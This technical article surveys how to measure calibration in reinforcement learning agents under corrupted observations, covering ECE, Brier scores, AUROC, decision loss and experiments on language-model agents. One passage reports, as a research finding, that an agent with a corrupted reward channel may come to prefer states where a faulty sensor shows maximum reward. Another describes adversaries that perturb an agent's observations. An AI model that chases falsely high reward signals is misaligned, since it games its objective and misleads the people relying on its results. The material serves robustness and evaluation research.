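# Calibrated confidence in reinforcement learning agents under corrupted observations

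## Confidence, calibration and corrupted observations in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system, called the agent, to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. Developers use it for game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models that work through a problem in many steps. In many of these uses, it matters both how often the agent succeeds and whether it can predict when it is about to fail, so that a person or a safer fallback can take over. An agent is calibrated when the probabilities of success it reports match how often it succeeds. For example, when it reports an 80% chance of success, it succeeds 80% of the time. Developers usually establish calibration under training conditions. The agent may or may not stay calibrated later, when lenses get dirty, sensors drift and messages arrive garbled.

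### Agents, observations and value

At any moment, the agent's environment is in some state, which includes everything about the environment that affects what happens next. The agent receives an observation, picks an action and collects a reward, a number that scores the step. The action helps determine the environment's next state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from first observation to final outcome. Training adjusts the policy to maximize average total reward. Many algorithms also learn a value estimate, which is a prediction of the total future reward from the agent's present situation.

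Designers usually discount the total reward by multiplying a reward that arrives *k* steps from now by γᵏ, where γ is a little below 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

In the simplest models, the agent observes the state directly. A robot in a maze sees only what is in front of it, through a noisy sensor. As Murphy points out, one image of a door may fit many places in the maze, each of which calls for a different action. The formal model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which a state *s* produces an observation *x* with probability O(x | s). An ideal agent would keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state it might be in. After each action and observation, it would update those probabilities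 by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to states that make the latest observation likely.

That revision requires knowing O, the behaviour of the sensors. Computing exact belief states is also intractable in most problems, so practical agents learn a neural network that maps each observation, or a sequence of recent ones, to an action. Whatever such an agent has learned about the reliability of its sensors is implicit in the network's weights and reflects how the sensors behaved during training.

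### What calibration claims

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that an agent states, or that someone reads from its internals, as its probability of success. The agent is calibrated if, for every value *c* that it reports,

P(success | confidence = c) = c.

The definition comes from work on prediction, where success means a correct answer. Under the version in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a classifier that makes 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, should get 80 of them right. The P in the equation refers to a joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, and the recalibration methods tested in the paper assume that training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. An agent is therefore calibrated only with respect to a particular distribution of situations, and its calibration has to be assessed again for a different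 one.

Calibration is also distinct from accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network on the same 100-category dataset. The larger network made fewer errors, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the smaller network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

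Discrimination, the ability of confidence to rank successes above failures, is a separate quality again. Suppose a warehouse robot attempts 100 episodes, half in daylight and half at dusk. It succeeds in 45 of the 50 daylight episodes and 15 of the 50 at dusk, so 60 in all. Three confidence reports could accompany exactly the same behaviour:

| Report | Daylight (success rate 0.9) | Dusk (success rate 0.3) | Calibrated? | Chance that a random success outranks a random failure (ties count half) |
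|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes | 0.50 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | yes | 0.81 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.80 | no | 0.81 |

Report A satisfies the equation perfectly but is useless for deciding which episodes to hand to a person, and relabelling its output would not help. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if it ignores its input and always outputs the overall success rate. Report C is badly overconfident but ranks episodes as well as B does, and relabelling its two numbers would repair it.

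A report can lose calibration when only the mixture of situations changes. If the robot in the example moves to a shift that runs only at dusk, report A becomes 0.3 too high, while B is as good as before. The sensor still works the same way in each kind of light, but A was calibrated only on average over the old mixture.

### Where an agent's confidence comes from

A classifier succeeds when it predicts the correct label, but success has to be defined for an agent that acts over many steps. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues count an episode as a success when its total reward reaches a chosen threshold. A confidence number may be the probability of that event or of a different one, or it may not be the probability of any event.

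Action probabilities are the most readily available candidate for a measure of confidence. A policy typically assigns a probability to each action it might take, and a high one looks like confidence, but it measures how likely the policy is to select that action, not how likely it is to succeed. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the first action earns all the reward and the second makes no difference. The best policy always takes the right first action and chooses between two second actions at random, so its action probability at the second step is 0.5 even though its success is certain. They also describe a hypothetical robot arm that learns by imitating experts who open and close the gripper at random while it holds nothing. Its policy may assign similar probabilities to opening and closing the gripper, although the choice has no bearing on success at that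 point. A policy can also assign a high probability to an action that fails. Action probabilities may still carry information about success, but extracting it requires comparing them with outcomes.

A value estimate comes closer. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end of an episode and 0 for failure, and there is no discount, the expected total reward is the probability of success under the current policy. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove a matching result for calibration: the success predictor with the lowest mean squared error at each point of an episode is the policy's value function. The equivalence depends on both the reward and the lack of a discount. With Murphy's discount of 0.99, an agent certain to succeed in 15 steps has a correct value of 0.86, and a reader who took this for a probability would call the agent underconfident. Where rewards are points in a game or metres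 walked, the value estimate forecasts a quantity, and there is no event to assign a probability to until someone sets a threshold.

Some systems train several value networks, or one network with several output heads, and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) use the variance across ten heads. They describe the relevant uncertainty as being about whether the chosen action is optimal, which differs from whether the agent will succeed, since the best available action may still fail. The variance is also not a probability. It tracks epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, but misses aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains however much data the agent has. For example, if all ten heads have learned that a task is a coin toss, their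 variance will be zero even though the agent will fail half the time.

A developer can instead train a separate predictor on recorded episodes labelled as successes or failures. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues build on one such predictor, SAFE, which uses the internal activations of a vision-language-action model (a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands). Such a predictor estimates the right event by construction, because its labels are the episodes' eventual outcomes. What it learns depends on its training episodes, including the policy that produced them and the sensors that policy used.

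Another source is verbalized confidence, which a language model states as part of its answer ("85% sure"). The instruction determines what the number refers to, such as the answer being correct or the whole task succeeding, and a vague instruction leaves this unclear. Because the model generates the number as text, like the rest of the answer, its agreement with success rates has to be measured.

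### Corruption as a channel

Several things can change between training and use, and they can harm calibration in different ways. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of more than sixty simulated tasks in which a tester can separately disturb what the agent receives, the action before it is executed, or the environment itself, for instance by lengthening a simulated robot's torso. Corrupted observations belong to the first group. Noise, blur, missing data or false content alters the agent's input while the underlying state stays the same. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car whose GPS reports the wrong position, although its true position is unaffected. The car plans its route from the wrong position and drives into a wall.

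*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) explains that a corrupted observation affects the future of an episode only if it changes what the agent does, whereas a change in dynamics, such as a slippery floor, alters the consequences of every action whether or not the agent notices. The same corrupted input usually feeds both the policy and the confidence estimate, so corruption can lower the success rate and shift the reported confidence at the same time. A calibrated agent stays calibrated if its confidence falls by the same amount as its success rate.

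Corrupted observations differ from a change of task, which changes what counts as success, and from corrupted reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents whose sensors or software report higher or lower rewards than the true ones. Such an agent may come to prefer states where a faulty sensor shows the maximum reward. Gu and colleagues classify false rewards as disturbed observations because the agent receives rewards as well as observations. The damage differs, however, because a value estimate trained on false rewards is calibrated, if at all, to those rewards rather than the true ones.

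We can model corruption as a channel K(x′ | x), the probability that a true observation *x* arrives as *x′*. A clean channel returns *x* every time. In Gu and colleagues' suite, the default channels add random noise, either Gaussian with a chosen mean and spread or uniform between two limits. Severity is the graded strength of a corruption, here the size of those parameters. These parameters affect agents differently. An agent with memory can average away noise that is centred on zero and drawn afresh at every step, but not a constant bias or an error that stays fixed for a whole episode. Gu and colleagues therefore let the tester choose how often a disturbance acts as well as its size.

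Putting the channel behind the original sensors gives the agent a new observation function:

O′(x′ | s) = Σₓ K(x′ | x) O(x | s).

An agent under fixed random corruption still faces a POMDP, but with less reliable observations. The same can be true of adversarial corruption. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, let an adversary replace the true state with any state within a distance ε, and note that the agent's problem reduces to a POMDP once the adversary's rule is fixed, even if that rule is randomized. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty that arises when the adversary instead chooses its rule in response to the policy. In their three-state task, an adversary that swaps the states' appearances reduces the ordinarily optimal policy's reward to zero, while a policy that acts at random still earns some reward.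 They conclude that ordinary observation probabilities cannot represent this worst case.

Calibration under adversarial corruption depends on the adversary, so P(success | confidence = c) has no definite value until the adversary is specified. Adversarial and random corruption of the same small size ε also differ in severity, because an adversary picks the most damaging direction and random noise rarely points that way.

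### The question of transfer

Suppose an agent's policy and confidence estimate are fixed after training, and the agent is calibrated under the training channel K₀, which may itself corrupt observations. The channel then changes to K₁. Calibration transfer means that an agent stays calibrated under conditions absent from training. We therefore ask whether P(success | confidence = c) = c still holds under K₁, and whether decisions that rely on the reported confidence are still good.

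An agent that was calibrated in training can become overconfident when its observations are corrupted. In a toy example, a courier robot reaches a junction where an arrow points to the correct corridor, left or right equally often. In training, the robot's camera reads the arrow correctly 90% of the time, and the robot follows the reading and reports 0.9 confidence. Then a smear on the lens reduces correct readings to 60%. The camera still outputs "left" and "right" about equally often, so the robot can't detect the smear from a single reading. It continues to report 0.9 confidence but succeeds 60% of the time.

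If the robot's reward is 1 for a delivery, -3 for a wrong turn and 0 for calling a person, it should proceed only when its chance of success exceeds 0.75. With the clean lens, proceeding yields an average reward of 0.6 per trip. With the smeared lens, the average is -0.6, but the robot never calls anyone because its confidence is still 0.9. If a milder smear had left 80% of readings correct, proceeding would still have been the right decision, with an average reward of 0.2, even though the confidence was wrong by 0.1.

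An agent can also be calibrated and still make poor decisions. A second robot might respond to any unfamiliar image by reporting 0.6, which happens to be its average success rate under the new channel. It is calibrated, but it calls for help on every trip, including the ones it would have completed. A test of transfer therefore has to measure discrimination and the losses from the agent's decisions as well as calibration. It also has to keep the agent fixed. If someone refits the confidence estimate on episodes recorded through K₁, or includes K₁ in training from the start, good calibration afterwards shows only that the agent can learn that channel, not that its calibration transferred.

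## Measuring calibration in an agent that acts over many steps

### One forecast per episode

Calibration is simplest to measure when an agent reports its confidence once per episode. Suppose the agent completes N episodes and reports confidence cᵢ in episode i. The outcome yᵢ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

The best-known measure of the gap between confidence and outcomes is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the episodes into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the success rate there:

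ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) |c̄ₖ − ȳₖ|

Bin k contains nₖ episodes, with average confidence c̄ₖ and success rate ȳₖ. The warehouse robot succeeded in 90% of its daylight episodes and 30% of its dusk episodes. Report C assigned confidences of 0.99 in daylight and 0.80 at dusk, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.295. Report A (always 0.60) and report B (0.90 in daylight and 0.30 at dusk) both have an ECE of zero, so ECE does not measure discrimination.

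ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, which discards the direction of the error, so an agent that ignores a dirty lens can have the same ECE as one that overreacts to it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a signed measure from psychology, average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence. However, overconfidence in some episodes can cancel underconfidence in others.

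The choice of bins also affects ECE. Errors can cancel inside a wide bin, while a narrow bin contains few episodes. If a bin holds ten episodes, each with a true success probability of 0.5, its success rate will differ from 0.5 by 0.12 on average by chance. An evaluation with 10,000 clean episodes and 100 corrupted ones could therefore show a higher ECE under corruption even if the agent were perfectly calibrated in both. Removing the bins doesn't solve the problem, because a slight change to perfectly calibrated forecasts can raise ECE sharply, as Hu and Wu (2024) point out in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. If an agent reports 0.5 in every episode and succeeds in half of them, its ECE is zero. Adding 0.001 to its confidence in every success and subtracting 0.001 in every failure raises the unbinned ECE to 0.499, because each reported value now has a success rate of exactly 1 or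 0.

The Brier score needs no bins, because it compares each forecast directly with its outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. If the true probability of success is p, the expected score for reporting c is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest at c = p. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use a standard decomposition of the score into two terms. If η(c) is the success rate among episodes in which the agent reports c, then

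Brier = E[(c − η(c))²] + E[η(c)(1 − η(c))].

The first term is a squared calibration error. The second is the uncertainty about the outcome left once the evaluator knows c, which is small when confidence separates near-certain successes from near-certain failures. Report A scores 0 + 0.24, report B scores 0 + 0.15, and report C scores 0.129 + 0.15 = 0.279, so C does worse than A even though it discriminates as well as B.

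The Brier score also depends on the base rate, the overall frequency of success. An agent that always reports the base rate p scores p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.05 when p is 0.05. If heavy blur cut an agent's success rate from 0.5 to 0.05, its Brier score could fall by four-fifths without any gain in forecasting skill. Reports should therefore compare an agent's Brier score with that of a constant base-rate forecast on the same episodes.

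AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a random success outranks a random failure:

AUROC = (1 / (n₁n₀)) Σ h(a, b)

The sum runs over every pairing of a success, with confidence a, and a failure, with confidence b. There are n₁ successes and n₀ failures, and h is 1 if a > b, ½ if a = b and 0 otherwise. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so the overconfident report C scores as well as B. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that, with all three methods it tested, stated confidence consistently exceeded the success rate but was still useful for ranking. AUROC is undefined when every episode fails, which may happen under severe corruption.

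Some studies look only at failures and average the confidence the agent reported in them. One motivation is that models can keep reporting high confidence on wrong answers when the image is corrupted, as *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Yang and Zhu, 2026) describes. However, a perfectly calibrated agent can also have a high average. If it always reports 0.8 and succeeds 80% of the time, its mean confidence on failures is 0.8. An agent that always reports 0 gets the best possible score, however often it succeeds.

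Average confidence on failures is easier to interpret alongside the same average on successes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the two and generally found no clear difference between models' confidence in correct and incorrect answers. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) instead counts the predictions with confidence above a threshold. For one model trained in that paper, 24.4% of wrong predictions but only 20.1% of correct ones were above 0.5, so high confidence was, if anything, a sign of error. With a different training method, the figures were 15.3% of wrong predictions and 32.1% of correct ones.

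*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) reports an overconfident-failure rate, the share of failures among the cases where the agent predicted success. The paper notes that fewer overconfident failures lower this rate only if the agent keeps predicting success about as often. Suppose an agent predicts success 50 times and fails in 10 of those cases, a rate of 20%. If it later predicts success only 5 times and fails in 2, the rate doubles to 40% even though overconfident failures have dropped from 10 to 2.

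### From steps to episodes

An agent that acts over many steps can report, at each step, its confidence that the step is right or that the whole episode will succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines calibration separately for each. Step-level calibration means that among steps with confidence p, a fraction p are right. Trajectory-level calibration means that, at each checkpoint separately, among the episodes that reach it with confidence r, a fraction r go on to succeed.

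Measuring step-level calibration requires a definition of a correct step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) argues that step correctness is ill-defined in long tasks, since many routes lead to the goal and several actions may be acceptable at once. Even when each step can be clearly labelled right or wrong, step-level calibration does not determine the probability that an episode succeeds. For example, if an agent is right with probability 0.95 at each of 20 steps, errors are independent, and any error is fatal, it completes 36% of episodes. If the errors all fall in the same 5% of episodes, it completes 95%. If it can undo its mistakes, it may complete nearly every episode.

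*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reduces the step confidences to one number per episode by taking the last, the lowest or the average. For an episode with confidences of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95, these are 0.95, 0.4 and 0.75. The lowest suits tasks in which one bad step causes failure, and the last suits tasks in which the final decision determines the outcome. None of the three is guaranteed to equal the probability of success, so each needs to be checked against outcomes.

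A developer can also use the complete record of an episode to estimate a single probability that the agent succeeded. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) does so by minimizing a proper scoring loss on recorded episodes, and *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) estimates the same quantity for coding agents. These estimates can help a person decide whether to accept finished work, but stopping a robot halfway through an episode requires a forecast from a partial history.

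All forecasts made during an episode share one outcome, so a hundred episodes of thirty steps yield 3,000 forecasts but only a hundred outcomes. An evaluator who treats the forecasts as independent will get error bars that are too narrow. Hathidara acknowledges this problem for one set of experiments, where the intervals come from resampling individual steps, and resamples whole tasks in the other set.

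Pooling the steps also gives long episodes more weight. In one environment, Hathidara's untrained agent succeeded in 20.1% of its episodes, but failures ran much longer, so only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful episodes, and that is the base rate for a pooled measure.

The difference in length also creates a shortcut. If successes are short and failures run to the time limit, a late step probably belongs to a failure. An agent whose confidence declines with every step will rank the steps well even if it has learned nothing about how the task is going. Whether the agent uses this shortcut matters under corruption, because corrupted camera images don't affect a step counter.

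### The sequential Brier score

One way to handle elapsed time is to score the forecasts at each point separately. Let hₜ be the history up to step t, f(hₜ) the agent's forecast at that step and Y the eventual outcome of the episode. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues define the sequential Brier score as

BS(f, t) = E[(f(hₜ) − Y)²],

where the expectation covers episodes produced by the policy under evaluation. An evaluator estimates it by averaging the squared error at step t over recorded episodes. It splits into the same two terms as the ordinary Brier score, now for a particular point in the episode, so an evaluator can tell whether late forecasts are better because they are better calibrated or because they discriminate better.

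The theorem by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues that links this score to the value function takes total reward R as its target. For any history h,

E[(f(h) − R)² | h] = (f(h) − E[R | h])² + Var(R | h).

The forecast affects only the first term, which is zero when f(h) equals the expected total reward given the history. That expectation is the reward already earned plus the value function:

f(hₜ) = r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁ + Q(hₜ, aₜ)

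Here Q is the version of the value function that also depends on the action aₜ the agent has just chosen. When the only reward is 1 for success at the end, R and Y are equal, which gives the equivalence described earlier.

The identity does not hold for every definition of success. Suppose a robot earns one point per parcel and success means at least 8 points. If it always ends with either 7 or 9, equally often, its expected total is 8 but its probability of success is 0.5. The best forecast of success is the probability of reaching the threshold, which cannot be determined from the expected total alone. The theorem also concerns an average over episodes from a given policy and observation channel. Corruption changes which states are likely given a history, so the best forecast for the same history may change too.

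The value function's current forecast should equal its average forecast one step later, a property that can be used without waiting for the episode to end. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues base a training method, temporal-difference calibration, on this property.

Episodes differ in length, so they report scores at fractions of an episode, such as halfway. This can again reward forecasts that only track elapsed time. In LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, an episode stops as soon as the robot completes the task, while a failure runs until the time limit. The halfway point of a success might be step 100 and that of a failure step 250, so a forecast that merely declined with time would separate the two. An agent in use cannot compute what fraction of the episode has passed, because it does not know when the episode will end. The problem disappears when all episodes have the same length,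 as in another of their datasets, where every recording lasts 50 steps. For AUROC, they avoid it by using forecasts only up to the length of the shortest episode of each task.

### Training an agent to forecast its own episodes

Hathidara's experiments use language models from the Qwen2.5 family, mostly the 7-billion-parameter version. The agents act in three text environments: household tasks in ALFWorld, text adventures in TextWorld and simulated online shopping in WebShop. At every step, the agent writes an action and a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the episode will succeed.

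Training uses group-relative policy optimization, in which the agent attempts the same task several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the others. In the live experiments, the training signal for a step is

(Y − Ȳ) + (r − r̄),

where Y is the attempt's outcome, r is a reward attached to the step, and the bars denote averages over the group. The main part of r is a calibration reward, a term that pays the agent for accurate confidence. By default it is 1 − (c − Y)², so the agent earns most in expectation by reporting its true probability of eventual success. A small bonus rewards confidence written in a readable format.

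Each live version also includes a term meant to spread out the confidences. In two of the four, this term is 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which favours values near 0.5. Adding it to the standard calibration reward makes the total improper, because the best report becomes (p + 0.2)/1.4 instead of p. An agent certain to fail therefore does best by reporting 0.14.

Hathidara calculates AUROC in four ways to find out what a trained agent has learned. Pooled AUROC compares every step of a successful attempt with every step of a failed one. Between-task AUROC replaces the confidence at each step with the average for that task, so only differences between tasks count. Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. Depth-matched within-task AUROC compares them only at the same step number, which also removes the effect of elapsed time.

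Pooled, between-task and within-task AUROC can differ widely for the same agent. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten at a hard task, and reports a confidence of 0.9 throughout the easy task and 0.1 throughout the hard one. If all attempts have the same length, its pooled and between-task AUROC are both 0.90 because its confidence is higher on the easy task. Its within-task AUROC is 0.50 because its confidence is the same in successful and failed attempts at the same task.

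Hathidara first trained agents offline, on recordings of one attempt per game by the untrained model. The pooled AUROC of the agents' confidence rose from 0.517 to 0.681 in ALFWorld, from 0.578 to 0.722 in TextWorld and from 0.462 to 0.850 in WebShop, although the WebShop test data contained only about 20 successful steps. A predictor that used just the step number and output length beat the trained agents in ALFWorld and TextWorld, with AUROCs of 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799 in the same order. After adjustment for both variables, the trained agents' confidence still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, against roughly 0.5 for the untrained model, so training had added some information beyond step number and output length.

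Six forms of calibration reward gave similar results offline in WebShop, with AUROC between 0.820 and 0.882. One of them, 1 − |c − Y|, is not a proper scoring rule, since an agent maximizes its expected value by reporting 0 or 1. Its AUROC of 0.839 is not evidence that it produces calibrated confidence, because AUROC depends only on how the confidence values are ranked.

In the live experiments, agents trained on their own attempts in ALFWorld, and Hathidara tested them on 128 separate tasks. A control agent received rewards for task success and readable format but not for calibration. The table gives the AUROC of the untrained agent and the range across the four agents with a calibration reward.

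| Comparison | Untrained | Trained with a calibration reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all steps | 0.740 | 0.742–0.799 |
| Step number alone, all steps | 0.817 | 0.827–0.845 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between-task, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within-task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Depth-matched within-task, all steps | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

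Over all steps, the step number ranked outcomes better than any agent's confidence did. Over the first three steps, the step number was no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), and agents trained with calibration rewards outperformed the control agent, which reached an AUROC of 0.708. The gain seems to come from recognizing hard tasks earlier. Before any feedback from the environment, pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, while within-task AUROC stayed at chance. Hathidara had chosen within-task AUROC over the first three steps as the main criterion in advance, and no agent met it. That comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

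The calibration figures look more impressive. ECE over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. The control agent's scores barely moved. But average confidence had fallen from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, in an environment where only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps led to success. An agent that always reported 0.057 would have had an ECE of about zero on those steps and a Brier score of

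0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054.

The step-level success rate ranged from 0.046 to 0.057 across the agents, so a constant forecast equal to each agent's rate would have a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the trained agents' scores. Hathidara makes the same point and attributes much of the improvement to learning the base rate. Training usefully corrected the untrained agent's severe overconfidence, but the all-steps Brier scores do not show skill beyond a constant forecast.

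The first three steps are a fairer test because the base rate there is about 0.2. A constant forecast of 0.201 scores 0.161. The trained agents did modestly better, scoring between 0.137 and 0.157, but the uncertainty intervals for all four include 0.161.

ECE also depends on which steps are included. The two agents with the lowest ECE over all steps, 0.053 and 0.054, had the highest over the first three, 0.133 and 0.116. The other two went from about 0.115 over all steps to about 0.05 over the first three. Compared with the whole episode, each agent's average confidence was only slightly higher at the start, but the success rate was about four times as high. An agent with nearly constant confidence can match one of those rates but not both. An agent can therefore have low ECE over pooled steps and still be poorly calibrated at individual checkpoints.

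Results elsewhere were mixed. A live agent in TextWorld improved its within-task AUROC by 0.070 over the first three steps, but comparison with the control did not show that the calibration reward caused the improvement. In WebShop, live agents succeeded in fewer than 2% of episodes, too few to judge. In ALFWorld, a 14-billion-parameter model's pooled AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, which could be due to chance. Each live ALFWorld version used a single training run.

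Hathidara tested agents on new tasks but gave them the same kind of clean text observations as in training, so the study provides evidence about calibration on new tasks but not under corruption. Its breakdown of AUROC into between-task and within-task discrimination is still useful for studying corruption. If corruption affects only some attempts at a task, an agent that notices should be less confident in those attempts. Within-task discrimination would capture this difference, but a between-task measure would miss it. The ALFWorld agents showed no clear improvement in within-task discrimination.

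### What miscalibration costs a decision-maker

A calibration error matters in practice when it changes a decision. Hu and Wu illustrate this with a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the rest. Rain falls on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, so ECE is 0.2. Someone who gains 1 for each correct choice and takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing from this error, because correcting the forecasts would not change their choice on any day.

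Their measure generalizes the example. Let U be the payoffs of a decision, and let σ(c) be the true success rate among cases with forecast c. The loss from miscalibration for that decision is the average of

U(best action given σ(c), y) − U(best action given c, y).

The Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) is the largest such loss over all possible decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Hu and Wu prove that

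ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

With an ECE of 0.2, some decision-maker loses at least 0.04, and none can lose more than 0.4. ECE and CDL approach zero together, but ECE can be much larger than the most any decision-maker can lose.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees that perfect calibration gives anyone who acts on forecasts. "No surprises" means that the average payoff is what the forecasts imply. "No regrets" means that relabelling the forecasts could not have improved that payoff. The courier robot's confidence of 0.9, for example, implies an average reward of 0.6 per trip. With the mild smear it earns 0.2, so the surprise is 0.4, but there is no regret because proceeding is still the right choice. With the heavy smear it earns −0.6, so the surprise is 1.2, and the regret is 0.6 because calling a person would have earned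 0.

Gopalan and colleagues show that if forecasts can take any value, no finite sample is enough to estimate either CDL or exact ECE, because each value may occur only once, with an observed success rate of 0 or 1. This is less of a problem for language models that state their confidence, since *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that they tend to round to the nearest 5%, so the same values recur. For the general case, Gopalan and colleagues make the loss possible to estimate by comparing the forecasts only with relabellings that preserve their order. This restriction excludes the right correction if corruption makes an agent more confident on degraded inputs than on clean ones, because that correction would reverse the order. A wider class in the same paper permits a limited number of reversals and remains tractable.

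CDL covers only the losses that correct labels would remove. Report A has a CDL of zero despite its lack of discrimination, so an evaluator needs the total payoff as well. In the umbrella example, carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather, but an agent that hands an episode to a person affects the episode's outcome. To learn whether the handover was necessary, the evaluator has to let the agent finish, in testing, the episodes it would have handed over.

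A risk–coverage curve shows how the failure rate changes as an agent attempts more of the cases it faces, starting with those it is most confident about. The evaluator ranks cases by confidence and plots the failure rate among the top-ranked cases as their share grows. With report B, the robot fails in 10% of the cases it attempts if it attempts only the most confident half, and in 40% if it attempts everything. With report A, it fails in 40% on average, whatever share it attempts.

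The success rate among the most confident cases is one point on such a curve. In Hathidara's live ALFWorld experiments, the most confident tenth of early steps led to success 49% of the time for the untrained agent and 56–66% of the time for the agents trained with a calibration reward. The benefit did not extend to choosing whole tasks. Among the half of tasks with the highest early confidence, the success rate was 36% for the untrained agent and 35–36% for the trained ones.

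Risk–coverage curves, like AUROC, depend only on how cases rank by confidence. A deployed system usually applies a fixed confidence threshold and cannot wait to see which cases will rank in the top tenth. If corruption raises every confidence by the same amount, the curve is unchanged, but more cases pass the threshold, including some that should not. To test whether a threshold transfers to corrupted observations, the evaluator should choose it on clean episodes, then count how many corrupted episodes pass it and how many of those fail.

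### Forecasts of a return

Many reinforcement learning agents predict a return, the total reward in an episode, instead of a probability of success. If the forecast is a single expected value, an evaluator can group situations with similar forecasts and compare the average forecast with the average return in each group, discounting rewards as the agent does. This comparison does not measure how widely returns vary.

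An agent that forecasts a whole distribution can also be tested on its quantiles. Under quantile calibration, returns fall below the forecast's 10% quantile in 10% of episodes, and likewise for every other quantile. An 80% interval then contains the return 80% of the time, which is the interpretation Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated Regression Against an Adversary Without Regret*, give for calibrated forecasts of real-valued outcomes. Their formal error measure considers one threshold at a time. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z. Among the occasions when F(z) = p, let ρ(z, p) be the fraction in which the outcome really is at most z, and let w(p) be the share of all occasions on which the forecast is p. The error at threshold z is

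C(z) = Σₚ w(p) |ρ(z, p) − p|,

which is ECE for the event that the outcome is at most z. The Brier score has a counterpart too, the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

The bracket 1[y ≤ z] equals 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise, so CRPS adds up the squared error in the forecast probability of that event over all thresholds z. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule that reflects both calibration and sharpness, the narrowness of the forecast. An agent that always predicts the full historical spread of returns may be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are not sharp.

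Interval coverage can stay the same even when an agent's predictions become too optimistic. Suppose that on clean images, 10% of a game agent's scores fall below its 80% prediction interval and 10% fall above it. On blurred images, 20% might fall below and none above. The interval would still contain 80% of the scores, so the shift would be visible only if each quantile were checked separately.

### Which measure answers which question

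| Question | Measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How far is confidence from the success rate? | ECE, with the same bins and sample sizes in each condition | Direction of the error; discrimination |
| Is confidence too high or too low overall? | Average confidence minus success rate | Errors that cancel |
| Are forecasts better than always reporting the base rate? | Brier score beside p(1 − p) | Whether calibration or discrimination is responsible, unless the evaluator separates the terms |
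| How confident is the agent when it fails? | Mean confidence on failures, beside the mean on successes | Whether either level matches a success rate |
| Does confidence rank successes above failures? | Pooled AUROC | Level of confidence; effects of task difficulty and elapsed time |
| Can the agent tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task? | Depth-matched within-task AUROC | Level of confidence; tasks where every attempt has the same outcome |
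| How good are forecasts at a given point in an episode? | Sequential Brier score at a fixed step | How much of the score reflects the base rate at that step |
| How much could miscalibration cost someone who acts on the forecasts? | Loss for a known decision, or CDL for the worst case | Losses from poor discrimination |
| How often does the agent fail if it attempts only its most confident cases? | Risk–coverage curve | Whether a fixed threshold still selects those cases |
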